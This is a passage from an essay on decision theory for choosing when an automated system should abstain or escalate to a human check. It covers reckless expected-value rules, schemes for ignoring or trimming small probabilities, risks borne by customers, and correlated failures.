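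Recklessness leads to a different absurdity. Beckstead and Thomas use it to construct a gamble that is better than every outcome it could produce. The corresponding case for losses is an error cost with an infinite mean. Under Chow's rule, such an error is worse than any certain finite loss, including every loss it could actually cause. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite gain above every certain finite gain.

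A designer who isn't sure whether losses have a limit can't settle the matter by averaging over both possibilities. If unlimited costs get any probability above zero, the average is reckless too, much as a small probability of a very heavy tail produced Weitzman's infinite expectation. These arguments support some limit on c, even though it leads to risk-seeking near that limit, but they don't support giving rare catastrophes extra weight.

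### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton defends a version of this idea, called Nicolausian discounting. Nicholas J. J. Smith defended a similar view in 2014, arguing that for any decision, there is some small probability below which a rational person needn't consider outcomes. He compared decisions to engineering, where parts need to be accurate only to within some tolerance.

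Beckstead and Thomas reply that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. A 1% chance of losing about a million dollars is made up of many much smaller chances, each of losing an exact amount. If each of these is below the limit, the designer ignores all of them and therefore the whole 1%.

A proposed improvement, called tail discounting, uses the very best and very worst outcomes only to break ties. If each ignored tail has probability ε, this amounts to range value at risk with β = ε and γ = 1 − ε, so it also ignores any error less likely than ε.

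The system is still reckless just above that limit. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and an error has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, a harmful enough error would justify any sacrifice to avoid it. But if its probability fell slightly, to below ε, the system would ignore it completely.

Pruss (2022) proposes to trim extreme values instead of discarding them. Outcomes beyond a limit T count as if they were exactly T, where the probability ε determines T. For a single input with p below ε, trimming still ignores the error, because the remaining outcomes are all harmless and T is therefore harmless too. Pruss thinks that trimming can answer the objection that even small probabilities matter in a long enough run. This is plausible if a designer trims the total loss, because over enough decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe rises above ε and the catastrophe counts again. But whether one error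 counts then depends on how many decisions the designer adds together, as it did with CVaR.

These rules may be impossible to repair completely. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, even one whose threshold varies with context, either produces verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for using zero. Evidence often isn't precise enough to determine very small probabilities, so rounding them down may sometimes be reasonable. This argument changes the estimate of p(x) but doesn't change the decision rule. However, imprecise evidence doesn't by itself favour zero. If the chance of an error is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a trillion, the average is about one in two billion. And if the model behind the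 estimate may be flawed, the correct estimate can be much higher than the model's.

Most decisions about abstaining don't involve probabilities this small. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* distinguishes events with a chance of about 10^(−20) from one-in-a-million risks, which can justify wearing a seatbelt. The post denies that one-in-a-million risks justify unlimited sacrifices. But they add up over many decisions, so a designer can't ignore them. The arguments for ignoring tiny probabilities may justify leaving bizarre disasters out of a system's decisions, but they give no reason to abstain more or less often at the probabilities that testing can measure.

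### Risks to other people

The arguments above assume that whoever sets the rule also bears the losses. But a company often bears the losses from abstentions while its customers or strangers bear those from errors. The company can also average out, across many customers, losses that would ruin any one of them.

Suppose a human check costs a company $50, and without it there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error that destroys a customer's savings of $200,000. The expected loss is $20, so a company that counted only money would skip the check. But if the customer would want $100 to accept the risk, skipping the check does more harm than the check costs. Valuing the risk at $100 amounts to setting c, the cost of an error, at $1 million. It is better to ask how much compensation people would want than how much they would pay to avoid the risk, because poor people can't pay much even to avoid terrible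 losses.

When nobody knows what the customer would want, Buchak argues that one should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. This protects people from having a stranger's tolerance for risk imposed on them, but it can be expensive when attitudes differ. Suppose the system serves 1,000 customers, of whom 990 would accept the risk for $10 and the other 10 would want $1,000. At $50 per check, checking every case costs $50,000 and removes risks that the customers value at $19,900. If customers can choose, the company can check only the ten most cautious for $500 and leave the others with risks they value at $9,900 in total. It is also unclear how to apply Buchak's principle when abstaining is dangerous, as in the ambulance example, because caution on behalf of the caller means more risk for other patients.

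A separate question is whether a risk is worse when it could harm many people at once. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death from a system's errors. If the errors are independent, about one person will probably die. If every error would come from the same flaw, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so people's caution about their own risk gives no reason to treat the shared flaw as worse. Any reason must come from harm that individual risks leave out, such as the loss of a whole town and of everyone who could have rebuilt it. That harm belongs in c, the cost of the shared failure, but a designer who calculates c by adding up individual deaths will miss it.
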